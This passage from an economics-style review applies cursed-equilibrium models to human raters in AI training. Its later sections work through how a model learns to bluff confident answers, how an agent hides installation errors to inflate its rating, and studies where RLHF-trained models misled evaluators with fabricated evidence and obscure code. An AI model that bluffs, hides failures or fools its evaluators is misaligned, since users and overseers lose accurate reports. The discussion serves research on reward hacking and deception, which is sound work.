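Esponda and Vespa (2014) ran an election experiment in which some participants learned whether their vote was pivotal. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021) studied asset markets, where placing a limit order, an instruction to trade only if the price reaches a set level, is equivalent to voting in advance. A careful trader considers what other people must know for the price to reach that level. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) studied adverse selection, the problem facing the used-car buyer. Cohen and Li conclude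 from all three experiments that people neglect what an event implies while it is hypothetical, but adjust appropriately once the uncertainty is resolved.

They say the same of an auction experiment with two wallets. In *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse* (Moser, 2019), participants first bid in the usual way. They then learned whether their bid had won, but not what they had earned, and could change the bid. The second stage gave them no new skill or incentive, only the fact that they had previously needed to imagine.

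Open auctions offer a similar comparison, because bidders can watch each other. Cohen and Li cite experiments by Levin and colleagues from 1996 and 2016, which found less cursed bidding in open auctions than in sealed ones when the prize was worth the same to everyone. Gonçalves and Hey (2011), however, found that people in a rising-price version of the two-wallet auction still bid as though they could learn little from the rival's behaviour. But with only two bidders, the auction ends as soon as one drops out, so the winner cannot act on what they learn from the rival's exit.

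Cohen and Li analyse three experiments on hypothetical thinking and find that the results contradict both standard equilibrium and the original cursed equilibrium, while the differences between treatments fit SCE. CSE predicts no difference between treatments in two of the experiments, and its definition does not cover the third. A defender of CSE could let χ be lower when people see the action, as Eyster and Rabin expected, but χ would then depend on the task as well as the person and would not be a stable trait.

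These comparisons show that seeing an event helps people infer, but they do not show that people then infer perfectly. An early version of SCE, as Fong and colleagues describe it, allowed for imperfect inference through a second parameter, ψ, for how fully players use what they have observed. With ψ below 1, players could still show some neglect after seeing an action, but only if they also neglected unseen actions. In a rater model built on this version, raters could make small errors in ordinary scoring and larger ones when writing rules for answers that nobody has seen yet.

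### Senders who expected no inference

Fong and colleagues' main laboratory evidence for CSE in signalling games comes from Brandts and Holt's *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993). In two of Brandts and Holt's games, a sender is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability and sends message I or S. The receiver sees the message and replies with C, D or E. The table gives the sender's payoffs.

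| Sender and reply | First game, message I | First game, message S | Second game, message I | Second game, message S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, reply C | 45 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Type 1, reply D | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Type 1, reply E | 30 | 45 | 50 | 100 |
| Type 2, reply C | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Type 2, reply D | 0 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Type 2, reply E | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In both games, standard theory allows an equilibrium in which every sender chooses I and another in which every sender chooses S. A common refinement, the *intuitive criterion*, restricts what receivers may believe about an unexpected message, which rules out the S equilibrium and leaves I as the prediction.

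In the later rounds, 97% of type 1 senders chose I in the first game, but none did in the second. Type 2 senders chose I at similar rates in both games, 46.2% in the first and 44.1% in the second.

Brandts and Holt suggested that senders were dealing with naive receivers, who think both types equally likely whatever the message. A receiver with that belief does best to reply C to either message in both games. A type 1 sender who expects C earns more by sending I in the first game and S in the second (45 against 30 in each case), which matches what type 1 senders did.

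A naive receiver in this sense is a CSE receiver with χ at 1. Lower values also work, because a cursed receiver always keeps a belief of at least $\chi/2$ in each type. For everyone to send I, senders must fear that the receiver will answer S with D. The receiver will do that only if the probability of type 1 after S is at most 2/7, so

$$\frac{\chi}{2} \le \frac{2}{7}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \chi \le \frac{4}{7}$$

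The equilibrium in which every sender chooses S and the receiver would answer I with D similarly requires the receiver to assign type 1 a probability of at most 1/3 after seeing I. This is possible only if $\chi \le 2/3$. When $\chi$ is above 2/3, receivers reply C to every message, so type 1 senders should choose I in the first game and S in the second.

The theory fits type 2 senders less well. If receivers always reply C, a type 2 sender gets 45 from S and 30 from I in both games, and so should never send I, but nearly half did. Fong and colleagues note that the theory does correctly predict no change between the games. Caution may partly explain why type 2 senders chose I in the second game, where I guarantees them 30 and S earns them nothing if the receiver replies with D or E.

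A more serious problem with using this result against SCE is that SCE also predicts that type 1 senders choose I in the first game and S in the second, even if every receiver draws perfect inferences. In a signalling game, SCE makes the sender the cursed player, and a fully cursed sender expects the same reply to either message. Given the payoffs in the table, a type 1 sender in the second game then does better with S whatever the reply. In the first game, the same sender does better with I unless the reply is E, which is never the receiver's best choice there. SCE is also wrong about type 2 senders in the same way.

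The two theories make different predictions about how receivers answer S in the first game. Given the senders' actual choices, S came from a type 1 sender only about 5% of the time. A receiver who knew this should reply D, and a cursed receiver would reply C only if χ were above about 0.52. The senders' choices don't show whether receivers made that mistake.

Lin and Tan's (2025) description of the experiment in *Cursed Job Market Signaling* fits this doubt. They write that a significant fraction of senders incorrectly believed that receivers neglected the link between message and type, and kept believing this after repetition. In CSE, however, senders correctly predict how receivers will react.

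Learning may matter too. Brandts and Holt studied how play adjusts over time and found that changes in payoffs could lead people towards different equilibria, even when standard theory allowed the same equilibria before and after the change. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* turns their account of belief formation into a formal model. That model correctly predicts which way people switch but not how fast, and a more general learning model predicts the speed better.

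### Wages that respond too little

Lin and Tan apply CSE to Michael Spence's classic model, in which workers get an education to show employers that they are productive. Education costs money and doesn't make anyone more productive, but it works as a signal because it is more expensive for less productive workers.

Suppose half of workers produce 50 and half produce 10, only the first group gets educated, and a firm pays each worker what it expects them to produce. A firm that infers correctly pays educated workers 50 and uneducated workers 10. With χ at 0.5, each wage moves halfway to the average of 30, so the firm pays 40 and 20. The wage gap shrinks from 40 to 20, and in general it is multiplied by $1-\chi$. Because the reward for education is smaller, less education is enough to deter the less productive workers from copying.

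Cursedness therefore makes this market more efficient, because workers reveal the same information with less wasted education. Lin and Tan show that this signalling persists at any χ below 1. When χ is 1, firms ignore education, so workers get none.

*Job-market signaling and screening* (Kübler, Müller and Normann, 2008) studies Spence's game in experimental markets. Education only partly separated the two kinds of worker, and wages were below the equilibrium level. CSE predicts low wages for educated workers, but incomplete separation could also cause them. In the example, if a fifth of the less productive workers also got educated, educated workers would produce 43 on average, and a firm that inferred perfectly would pay them 43 instead of 50. An estimate of χ therefore has to compare wages with what educated workers in the experiment actually produced.

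The amount of education workers buy can't distinguish the theories by itself, for the same reason that the messages in Brandts and Holt's games can't. An SCE worker underestimates how much wages respond to education, and so may buy too little even if firms respond correctly. Wage offers are better evidence because they show what someone did after seeing another person's action. An employer who sets a wage after seeing a certificate also resembles a rater who scores an answer after reading it.

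Kübler and colleagues also ran a screening version of the game, in which the uninformed side moves first. An employer therefore has to decide what education would be worth before seeing who gets it, which is more like writing a rubric than rating outputs.

### Learning from silence and inaction

The strongest published estimate of neglect after observation comes from the dirty faces game, in which players can learn about their own face when the other player waits. The original cursed equilibrium predicts that a player who sees a dirty face will claim in the second period or never. CSE also allows later claims. If $p = 0.5$, a correct claim earns 0.25 and χ is 0.5, CSE predicts a claim in period 3, after the other player has waited twice, while the original cursed equilibrium predicts that the player will never claim.

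Fong and colleagues fitted CSE to data from Lin's experiments on this game, allowing for random mistakes that become less common as they become more costly. The best-fitting χ was 1.00, with a standard error of 0.11. Adding cursedness to a model with random mistakes alone improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −1863 to −1823 ($p < 0.001$). Taken at face value, the estimate means that players learned nothing from seeing others wait.

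Other explanations remain possible. The other player's waiting is informative only if that player would have claimed on seeing a clean face, so someone who doubts that the other player is paying attention has good reason to learn less from the waiting. Lin ran the experiments to study cognitive hierarchies, in which people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. The test above compares cursedness with noisy but otherwise correct inference, so it does not rule out limited reasoning.

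People face a similar problem when they interpret the silence of someone who can choose what to disclose. Suppose the quality of a seller's product is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller can prove its quality or say nothing, and wants buyers to think as well of it as possible. If buyers reason correctly, sellers with the best products disclose. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the best of the remaining sellers disclose too, and this continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

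With cursed buyers it stops early. Let sellers below some quality $c$ stay silent. Buyers who apply the one-shot formula to silence expect a quality of $50\chi + (1-\chi)c/2$, and the seller at $c$ is indifferent when this equals $c$. Solving gives

$$c = \frac{100\chi}{1+\chi}$$

At $\chi = 0.5$, the worst third of sellers stay silent. Buyers estimate these sellers' quality at 33, but it averages about 17. Fully cursed buyers would estimate silent sellers' quality at 50, and half of all sellers would stay silent.

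Eyster and Rabin studied a political version, in which candidates decide whether to reveal past indiscretions or future plans. Cursed voters don't assume the worst of a candidate who says nothing, so candidates with moderately bad news can hide it. Eyster and Rabin found support for this prediction in an experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989).

Senders can also cause incomplete disclosure. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, note that experimenters have often found incomplete disclosure and have suggested that senders don't think enough steps ahead. A seller of quality 60 may fail to foresee that higher-quality sellers will disclose and that buyers will then take silence as a sign of low quality. To test this, Benndorf and colleagues compare a game in which people decide simultaneously with one in which they decide more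 or less in sequence. The price buyers put on a silent seller's product is therefore a more direct measure of cursedness than the number of sellers who stay silent.

SCE has trouble explaining any neglect that remains here, because the buyer has seen that the seller said nothing and the player has seen that the partner waited. People may notice an action more readily than the lack of one, a distinction that neither theory makes. If so, a rater might learn a good deal from an odd phrase in an answer and much less from a missing source or warning. The same weakness would matter when an assistant's log contains no errors and the user has to work out whether none occurred or the assistant hid them.

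### Repetition and experience

Some tasks let people watch the same player many times. Fong and colleagues derive CSE's predictions for a market game that Jung, Kagel and Levin ran in 1994. A monopolist faces eight possible entrants, one per period. With probability 1/3 the monopolist is strong and fights every entrant. A weak monopolist would earn more in any one period by giving way, but may fight early on to look strong. A possible entrant gets 95 for staying out, 150 for entering if the monopolist gives way, and 80 for entering if the monopolist fights.

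A cursed entrant learns little from a fight, so fighting is a poor deterrent. A weak monopolist therefore has less reason to fight, which makes entry more attractive. By Fong and colleagues' formula, entry should begin in period 5 if entrants infer correctly, in period 2 if χ is 0.5, and in period 1 if they are fully cursed. The timing of entry is quite sensitive to χ, but an entrant who doesn't think about the monopolist's reputation might also enter early.

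In their working paper, Fong and colleagues also apply CSE to votes held in stages. They show that cursed voters are less likely to vote strategically, that is, to vote against their preferred option in an early round to get a better final result. Experiments from the 1970s and 1980s found that inexperienced voters who didn't know each other's preferences mostly voted sincerely. This agrees with CSE, but sincere voting is also the easiest way to vote, so it is weak evidence for any particular error.

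Practice in another person's role might help more than repetition. Tan (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, applies CSE to a buyer and a seller who each know something the other doesn't. The model predicts that the information they convey, and whether the right trades happen, depend on the size of the stakes and on how unequal their information is. One of Tan's two experiments concerns that inequality, and the other examines whether experience in different roles affects cursed behaviour. A buyer who has been a seller has had to decide which offers to accept, and may find it easier to see what a seller's acceptance implies. Similarly, a rater could write some answers from hidden documents before judging other people's.

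### Estimates of χ

Published estimates of χ vary widely. The table gives the figures from the wallet auction and the dirty faces game.

| People and task | What they had to learn from | Best-fitting χ |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced bidders, wallet auction | Winning, which they had to imagine | 0.63 |
| Inexperienced bidders, wallet auction | Winning, which they had to imagine | 1.48 |
| Players in the dirty faces game | Another player's waiting, which they saw | 1.00 |

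The tasks in the table differ in much more than what people could see, and each estimate includes the effects of any other errors the fitted model leaves out, as the figure of 1.48 obviously does. The table is therefore not evidence that observation makes people more cursed than experienced bidders.

Eyster and Rabin report that any χ above 0 and up to 0.6 fits better than standard theory in every experiment they analysed, except in one condition of one experiment. This is good evidence against perfect inference, but it does little to narrow down the value of χ. One of their weaker cases was a jury experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000). Large juries behaved as cursed equilibrium predicts, but small ones gave it no direct support. Even so, once Eyster and Rabin allowed for how much each error cost, jurors made errors of the cursed kind more often than the opposite kind.

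In games where a sender's messages don't directly affect payoffs, a high estimate of χ could also reflect a general reluctance to update beliefs rather than cursedness specifically. In these games, CSE coincides with a model of prior-biased inference by Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023), in which receivers stay too close to their initial belief.

An average χ can hide large differences between people, and Eyster and Rabin let χ vary from person to person in much of their data analysis. In the earlier example of the badly matched model, a rater wrongly prefers the model's confident answers once χ passes 0.625. If every rater has a χ of 0.5, all of them correctly choose the hedge, apart from random error. If half have a χ of 0 and half have a χ of 1, the average is still 0.5, but half of the raters choose the wrong answer.

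None of the three estimates in the table comes from the task most like ordinary rating, in which someone reads a message and judges the context behind it. The experiments on votes, trades and auctions suggest that χ should be lower in this task than in a sealed auction, and the evidence on silence suggests that it may be above zero. Fong and colleagues still hoped in May 2026 that their comparison would help researchers design experiments to test the two theories, or to identify people with different kinds of cursedness in the same setting. Until someone runs such an experiment with raters, a single value of χ borrowed from this literature would be little better than a guess, and a range that includes zero is easier to defend.

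## What a model learns from raters who neglect context

In the earlier confident-or-hedged example, the model's habits were fixed. Training changes those habits, and a rater who knows how the model behaves will then read its answers differently, so the model's behaviour and the rater's beliefs must be worked out together. The calculations below do this using cursed sequential equilibrium (CSE). Like the earlier ones, they are illustrations, not published results.

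### How much bluffing a cursed rater tolerates

As before, a confident answer is worth 1 if the documents support it and −1 if they don't, and the stock hedge is worth 0. The documents support an answer 40% of the time. Assume the model always answers confidently when it has support, and let $b$ be the probability that it bluffs, meaning it gives a confident answer without support.

The rater compares each answer with the stock hedge, and the model earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the model hedges, the two answers are equally good and it wins half the time. Bluffing therefore pays if confident answers win more than half of their comparisons. If they win less than half, the model does better to hedge. A bluffing rate between 0 and 1 can last only if the rater is indifferent, which means believing that a confident answer has support with probability one half:

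$$0.4\chi + (1-\chi)\,\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6b} = \frac12$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5-6\chi}{5-4\chi}$$

| χ | How often the model bluffs without support | Share of confident answers that lack support | Average true quality of all the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 40% | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 20% | 0.30 |
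| 5/6 | 0 | 0% | 0.40 |

The model bluffs less when the rater is more cursed. A confident answer succeeds only if the rater's belief reaches 50%, but the prior is 40%, and a cursed rater's belief stays close to the prior. To persuade this rater, the model has to make its confidence more informative than a careful rater would require.

When $\chi$ is above 5/6, the rater prefers the hedge to a confident answer even if the model never bluffs and so every confident answer is right. The rater's belief after a confident answer is then $1 - 0.6\chi$, which is less than one half. Training on these choices would teach the model to hedge even when it has good documents, so the assumption that supported answers are always confident becomes hard to maintain.

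With a prior of 60%, the model can answer confidently every time. Its confidence is then uninformative, so the rater's belief stays at 60% for every χ, and the rater values the confident answer at 0.2. The rater approves, and the model bluffs whenever it lacks support. Even a rater who infers perfectly would approve, because an answer that is right 60% of the time is better than a hedge.

The stakes matter as well as the prior. Under the earlier alternative of −3 for an unsupported confident answer, the required belief rises to 75%, so a prior of 60% would no longer be enough. The model would bluff half the time at χ = 0 and only 17% of the time at χ = 0.5. Cursed raters are thus not always easier to fool, though a badly matched model with fixed habits could fool them. A rater who follows sequential cursed equilibrium (SCE) infers correctly from an answer they have read, so the model would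 bluff at the χ = 0 rate however cursed that rater was.

### How training could reach that rate

The model can reach these rates without reasoning about the rater. Suppose it starts by bluffing 20% of the time, the prior is 40%, and χ is 0.5. Raters who know how often it bluffs give a confident answer a 58% chance of having support, and so value it at 0.17. A reward model learns that value and assigns it to every confident answer, with or without support, because it isn't given the documents either. Reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of bluffing by $e^{1.7}$, or about 5.4.

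What happens next depends on whether the developer collects new labels. In the table, each round of training starts from the model that the previous round produced.

| Rounds of training | Bluffing rate with new labels each round | Bluffing rate if the first labels are reused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 42% | 88% |
| 3 | 45% | 98% |
| 4 | 44% | over 99% |

With new labels, raters notice that the model bluffs more and mark confident answers down, and the bluffing rate settles at the 0.44 in the earlier table. But with a penalty weight of 0.05, each round overshoots so far that the rate ends up swinging between about 0.20 and 0.88. With the old labels, the reward for confidence never falls, and the model ends up bluffing almost every time.

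### Raters whose beliefs don't follow the model

Reusing old labels has the same effect as using a rater who never updates their beliefs as the model changes. Lang and colleagues analyse raters of this kind in general. In their software installation example, the agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then install CUDA, software that needs those drivers. A successful installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can log errors as usual or suppress them, and hiding a failure loses the user a further $r$.

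If only the drivers appear in the log, the rater assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure and the rest to the agent having stopped there. The table shows the results of Lang and colleagues' formulas for two of their cases, both with $r = 1$.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, $p_H = 0.5$ | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, $p_H = 0.9$ |
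|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Training selects the behavior with the highest apparent value. In the first case, that behavior is hiding errors, although logging them is better for the user. Hiding has a higher apparent value than logging whenever $p_H$ is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 5/6 here. In the second case, the rater is suspicious enough to prevent hiding, but also suspects an agent that sensibly stopped. The agent gets a better rating by openly attempting an installation that will almost certainly fail than by stopping.

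Lang and colleagues define the two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates the policy by more on average than the reference policy, and the policy looks better than the reference.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the policy by less on average than the reference policy, but the policy is truly worse than the reference.

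Neither definition mentions the agent's intentions. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can still be harmful because providing the information can take too much away from the task itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training prefers a policy that is not truly best, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The proof is short. Write $J$ for a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its apparent value, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average overestimate and underestimate. Then

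$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

Going from the best policy to the one that training prefers raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side increases. The right side can increase only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

A second example shows that sometimes no fixed level of trust is right. The agent has installed Python and can also try to install NumPy, a library. Its usual log shows nothing when this succeeds, so the rater can't tell success from not trying. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success. A rater who believes there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success teaches the agent to stop and take credit for an installation it never attempted. A less trusting rater teaches it to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. Neither rater teaches the agent to attempt the installation with its usual log, which is best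 for the user.

These raters differ from cursed ones in what they know about the agent. In Lang and colleagues' model, a rater always forms the same belief from a given log. The rater may use perfect Bayesian reasoning, but starts from expectations about how agents behave that don't change as training changes the agent. A cursed rater knows how the agent currently behaves but uses that knowledge incompletely, so their belief moves $1-\chi$ of the way when the behavior changes, and stays fixed only if they are fully cursed.

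Perfect reasoning about a known policy closes the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$, but a model facing a rater with χ = 0 still bluffs two times out of three in the bluffing game. It does so because it takes the rater's response to confident answers as given, so each bluff benefits from the trust that supported answers have earned. If the model instead maximised the average believed value of its answers, and training accounted for how the whole policy affects the rater's beliefs, bluffing would only lower that average.

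Cursedness can undo this. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are confident. With a prior of 60%, the average believed value is

$$J_{\text{obs}} = 1.2(1-\chi) + (1.2\chi - 1)\,c$$

This falls as $c$ rises if χ is below 5/6, so the best policy never bluffs. If χ is above 5/6, it rises with $c$, so the best policy always bluffs. Under this form of training, a heavily cursed rater is easier to fool than a careful one.

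### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for human approval makes people worse at judging its answers. They used two small models (about 7 billion parameters each). One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choices. The other wrote code to solve programming problems.

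Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task, and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, people had checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average.

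People then judged answers produced before and after training, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
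|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. The trained question-answering model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read and passed people's own tests but failed others. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often.

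The evaluators had the story in front of them, so their main difficulty was a lack of time. They also had no way of knowing that the model's habits had changed. Someone who reasoned perfectly from experience with the earlier model could have made similar mistakes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the evaluators were cursed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on the account of how the models came to be misleading. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were never given the story. The question-answering model received only the opening, which in about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Without the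 story, a reward model could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original rise in reward and fall in accuracy did not return. The missing story text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but it may not produce the original pattern by itself.

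They did not repeat the human study and reran only one of the three training set-ups. In the programming task they found a milder version of the problem, in which about a third of the prompts were cut off. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the reward model's information was part of the design, though their paper had not mentioned it.

The human results still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They may be better evidence about hidden context. A model trained with an evaluator that could not see the relevant document learned to argue persuasively, and its arguments then worked on people who had the document but little time to read it. The cause in that case was missing information, since the reward model could not check the arguments against the document.

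### Learning to predict the evaluator

An AI system that has information its evaluator lacks could learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study when this makes the system dishonest. They call an answer honest if it states what the system considers most likely to be true. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider true.

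Their first theorem concerns *learnable* mistakes, where the evaluator's most likely verdict, given the information available to the system, differs from the most likely truth. If such mistakes occur in training, every system that performs optimally there is an evaluation simulator. The system is rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict, so its optimal answer is false wherever the verdict and the truth predictably differ.

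Random mistakes need not have this effect. If an evaluator gets one in five yes-or-no questions wrong for no predictable reason, the correct answer is still the best prediction of the verdict. The noise in the rating model's Bradley-Terry formula resembles these random mistakes, whereas a cursed rater's belief shifts predictably towards the prior.

Only a third of the badly matched model's confident answers have support. Suppose a second AI system sees the documents, must say whether each confident answer has support, and is rewarded for agreeing with a rater who can't see the documents. A rater with χ = 0.8 puts the chance of support at 55% and so always says yes. The second system learns to say yes too, and is wrong two times out of three. If the rater instead infers perfectly and always says no, the system learns to say no and is wrong one time in three. Hiding the documents from the rater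 is therefore enough to teach the system mistakes, and in this example cursedness makes them twice as common.

The theorem assumes that the system chooses the best available answer in every training situation, which no real model does. It also assumes that the system makes a single decision for a single reward, that the best decision depends on the circumstances, and that the system's answer influences nothing except its reward. The last assumption excludes ordinary rating, where the rater learns about the context from the answer they are scoring. The second system above satisfies it because the rater forms a view from the first model's answer. Even when all these assumptions hold, the result covers almost all environments, not every one.

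Friedl and colleagues also prove a weaker result for evaluators who make no mistakes in training. Suppose an engineer correctly labels all the code in the training data but would miss subtle faults in harder code. A system that reports whether code is correct and a system that predicts the engineer's label would behave identically in training but differently afterwards. If the training method does not favor either of two equally capable systems, it may produce either one. The theorem shows that this risk exists but does not estimate how likely it is.

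### Whether language models play strategically

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models adopt an equilibrium strategy when they give advice. The model played the sender in the same kind of number-guessing game as in the earlier example of limited communication. The bias is how far above the true number the sender wants the guess to be.

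In the most informative standard equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. With a bias of 0.01 there are seven intervals, and with a bias of 0.12 there are two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. A larger bias allows fewer intervals because the sender has more reason to exaggerate.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, the models' messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96 on average across the biases, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in equilibrium. These averages leave out one model that often ignored the required format. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows this habit can subtract the bias. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

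When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the models with extended reasoning named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models almost never did. Without this hint, no model adopted the equilibrium. The hint supplied much of the solution, and the formula for the rest is standard, so the models may have recalled the answer instead of deriving it.

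The models would have done worse in this test by playing the equilibrium. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned what each message implied about the number. Against it, a sender who reveals everything loses the square of the bias, which is 0.014 when the bias is 0.12. The equilibrium's two-interval strategy loses 0.050, because it also makes the receiver's guesses less accurate. Revealing everything would also lose less against a cursed receiver with any χ below 1 who knew the sender's habits. The models' openness may therefore reflect honesty, habit or a good choice of strategy, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that they still need to test a game in which a vague sender does better.

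The benchmark is evidence against assuming that a model will work out an equilibrium from a description of the game. We can infer less from it about training, which can make a rewarded habit more common whether or not the model understands why the habit is rewarded. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents trained by reinforcement learning to send messages in games of this kind did tend to reveal less as their bias grew.

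## How real raters depart from the assumptions

The bluffing rates calculated above depend on the assumptions that raters know how often the documents support an answer and how often the model currently bluffs, that all raters have the same fixed χ, and that each rater chooses the answer they value more, apart from random error. Real raters depart from all of these assumptions. Some departures only change the size of the predicted error, while others reverse it or require a different kind of model. The worked examples below are again illustrations, not published results.

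### Contexts and their odds

A rater who reasons perfectly from a wrong prior can look cursed. The badly matched model's documents support an answer 60% of the time, and one in three of its confident answers has support. By Bayes' rule, a rater who thinks the documents support an answer 80% of the time would give a confident answer a 57% chance of support. An analyst who assumed that this rater knew the true prior would estimate χ at 0.89. A rater who put the prior at 40% would arrive at 18%, which is so low that the analyst would need a negative χ to explain it. A wrong prior can therefore affect both the size of the rater's error and its direction, but the formulas still work if the analyst uses the rater's own prior.

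The formulas cannot account for a context that never occurs to the rater. Such a context has a prior of zero, which neither Bayes' rule nor the cursed version can raise, and the definition of CSE excludes it. Describing a PRISM participant who never suspected a word limit would require a different kind of model, in which the rater's list of contexts is incomplete.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues found in *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) that raters' verdicts can change when they learn more about the context of a query. They collected 1,881 queries too vague for raters to judge the answers well, and had AI models invent the missing details as follow-up questions and answers. If someone asks whether coffee is good for you, for example, it helps to know whether they have hypertension. People then compared answers from three pairs of models on 100 queries per pair, with three people judging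 each comparison. The table gives the percentage of queries each model won; the rest were ties.

| Models compared | Nobody saw the context | Only evaluators saw it | Models and evaluators saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.2, 48.8 | 40.9, 50.5 | 52.8, 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 58.8, 37.5 | 45.9, 36.5 | 55.6, 24.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | 38.8, 54.1 | 36.7, 50.0 | 49.4, 34.5 |

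The human ranking reversed in two of the three pairs, but only when the models had the context too, so the reversals may just mean that some models use context better than others. Giving the context to evaluators alone changed no human ranking, though it cut Claude's lead from 21 points to 9. It reversed the automated judges' rankings in all three pairs, one of which had been almost level. People also agreed with each other 3 to 5 points more often, but these increases were not statistically significant.

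In the middle column, the models wrote their answers without the context, so even a perfect reasoner could not have inferred it from the answers, and χ therefore makes no difference. A test of cursedness needs a model that sees the context and evaluators who don't, the one combination that Malaviya and colleagues left out. Their results show that context affects verdicts, which is necessary for cursedness to do harm, but not whether people neglect the traces that context leaves in answers.

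A rater who has the context may still not know how much it matters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 ChatGPT users compared pairs of model answers to their own past queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. When the instructions pushed the model to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. An AI judge that received the same details matched users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and chose the personalised answer more often than users did. The judge had $z$ but misjudged $u(y,z)$, the quality of the answer in that context. Human raters who work from a written description of someone else's situation might also misjudge it, in either direction.

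### The model's habits

CSE lets raters underuse their knowledge of how the model behaves, but it assumes that they have this knowledge. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters rely instead on an imagined version of the system they are judging. If a self-driving car takes a short road along a cliff, whether that was a good choice depends on how well the car will steer for the rest of the way. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, their formula for the chance that a rater prefers path 1 to path 2 is

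$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{\text{path 1}} A^{\text{belief}} - \sum_{\text{path 2}} A^{\text{belief}}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $A^{\text{belief}}$ is how much better each action is than what the imagined system would do on average in the same situation, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the rater picks the better path.

To test whether such beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online and randomly split them into three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

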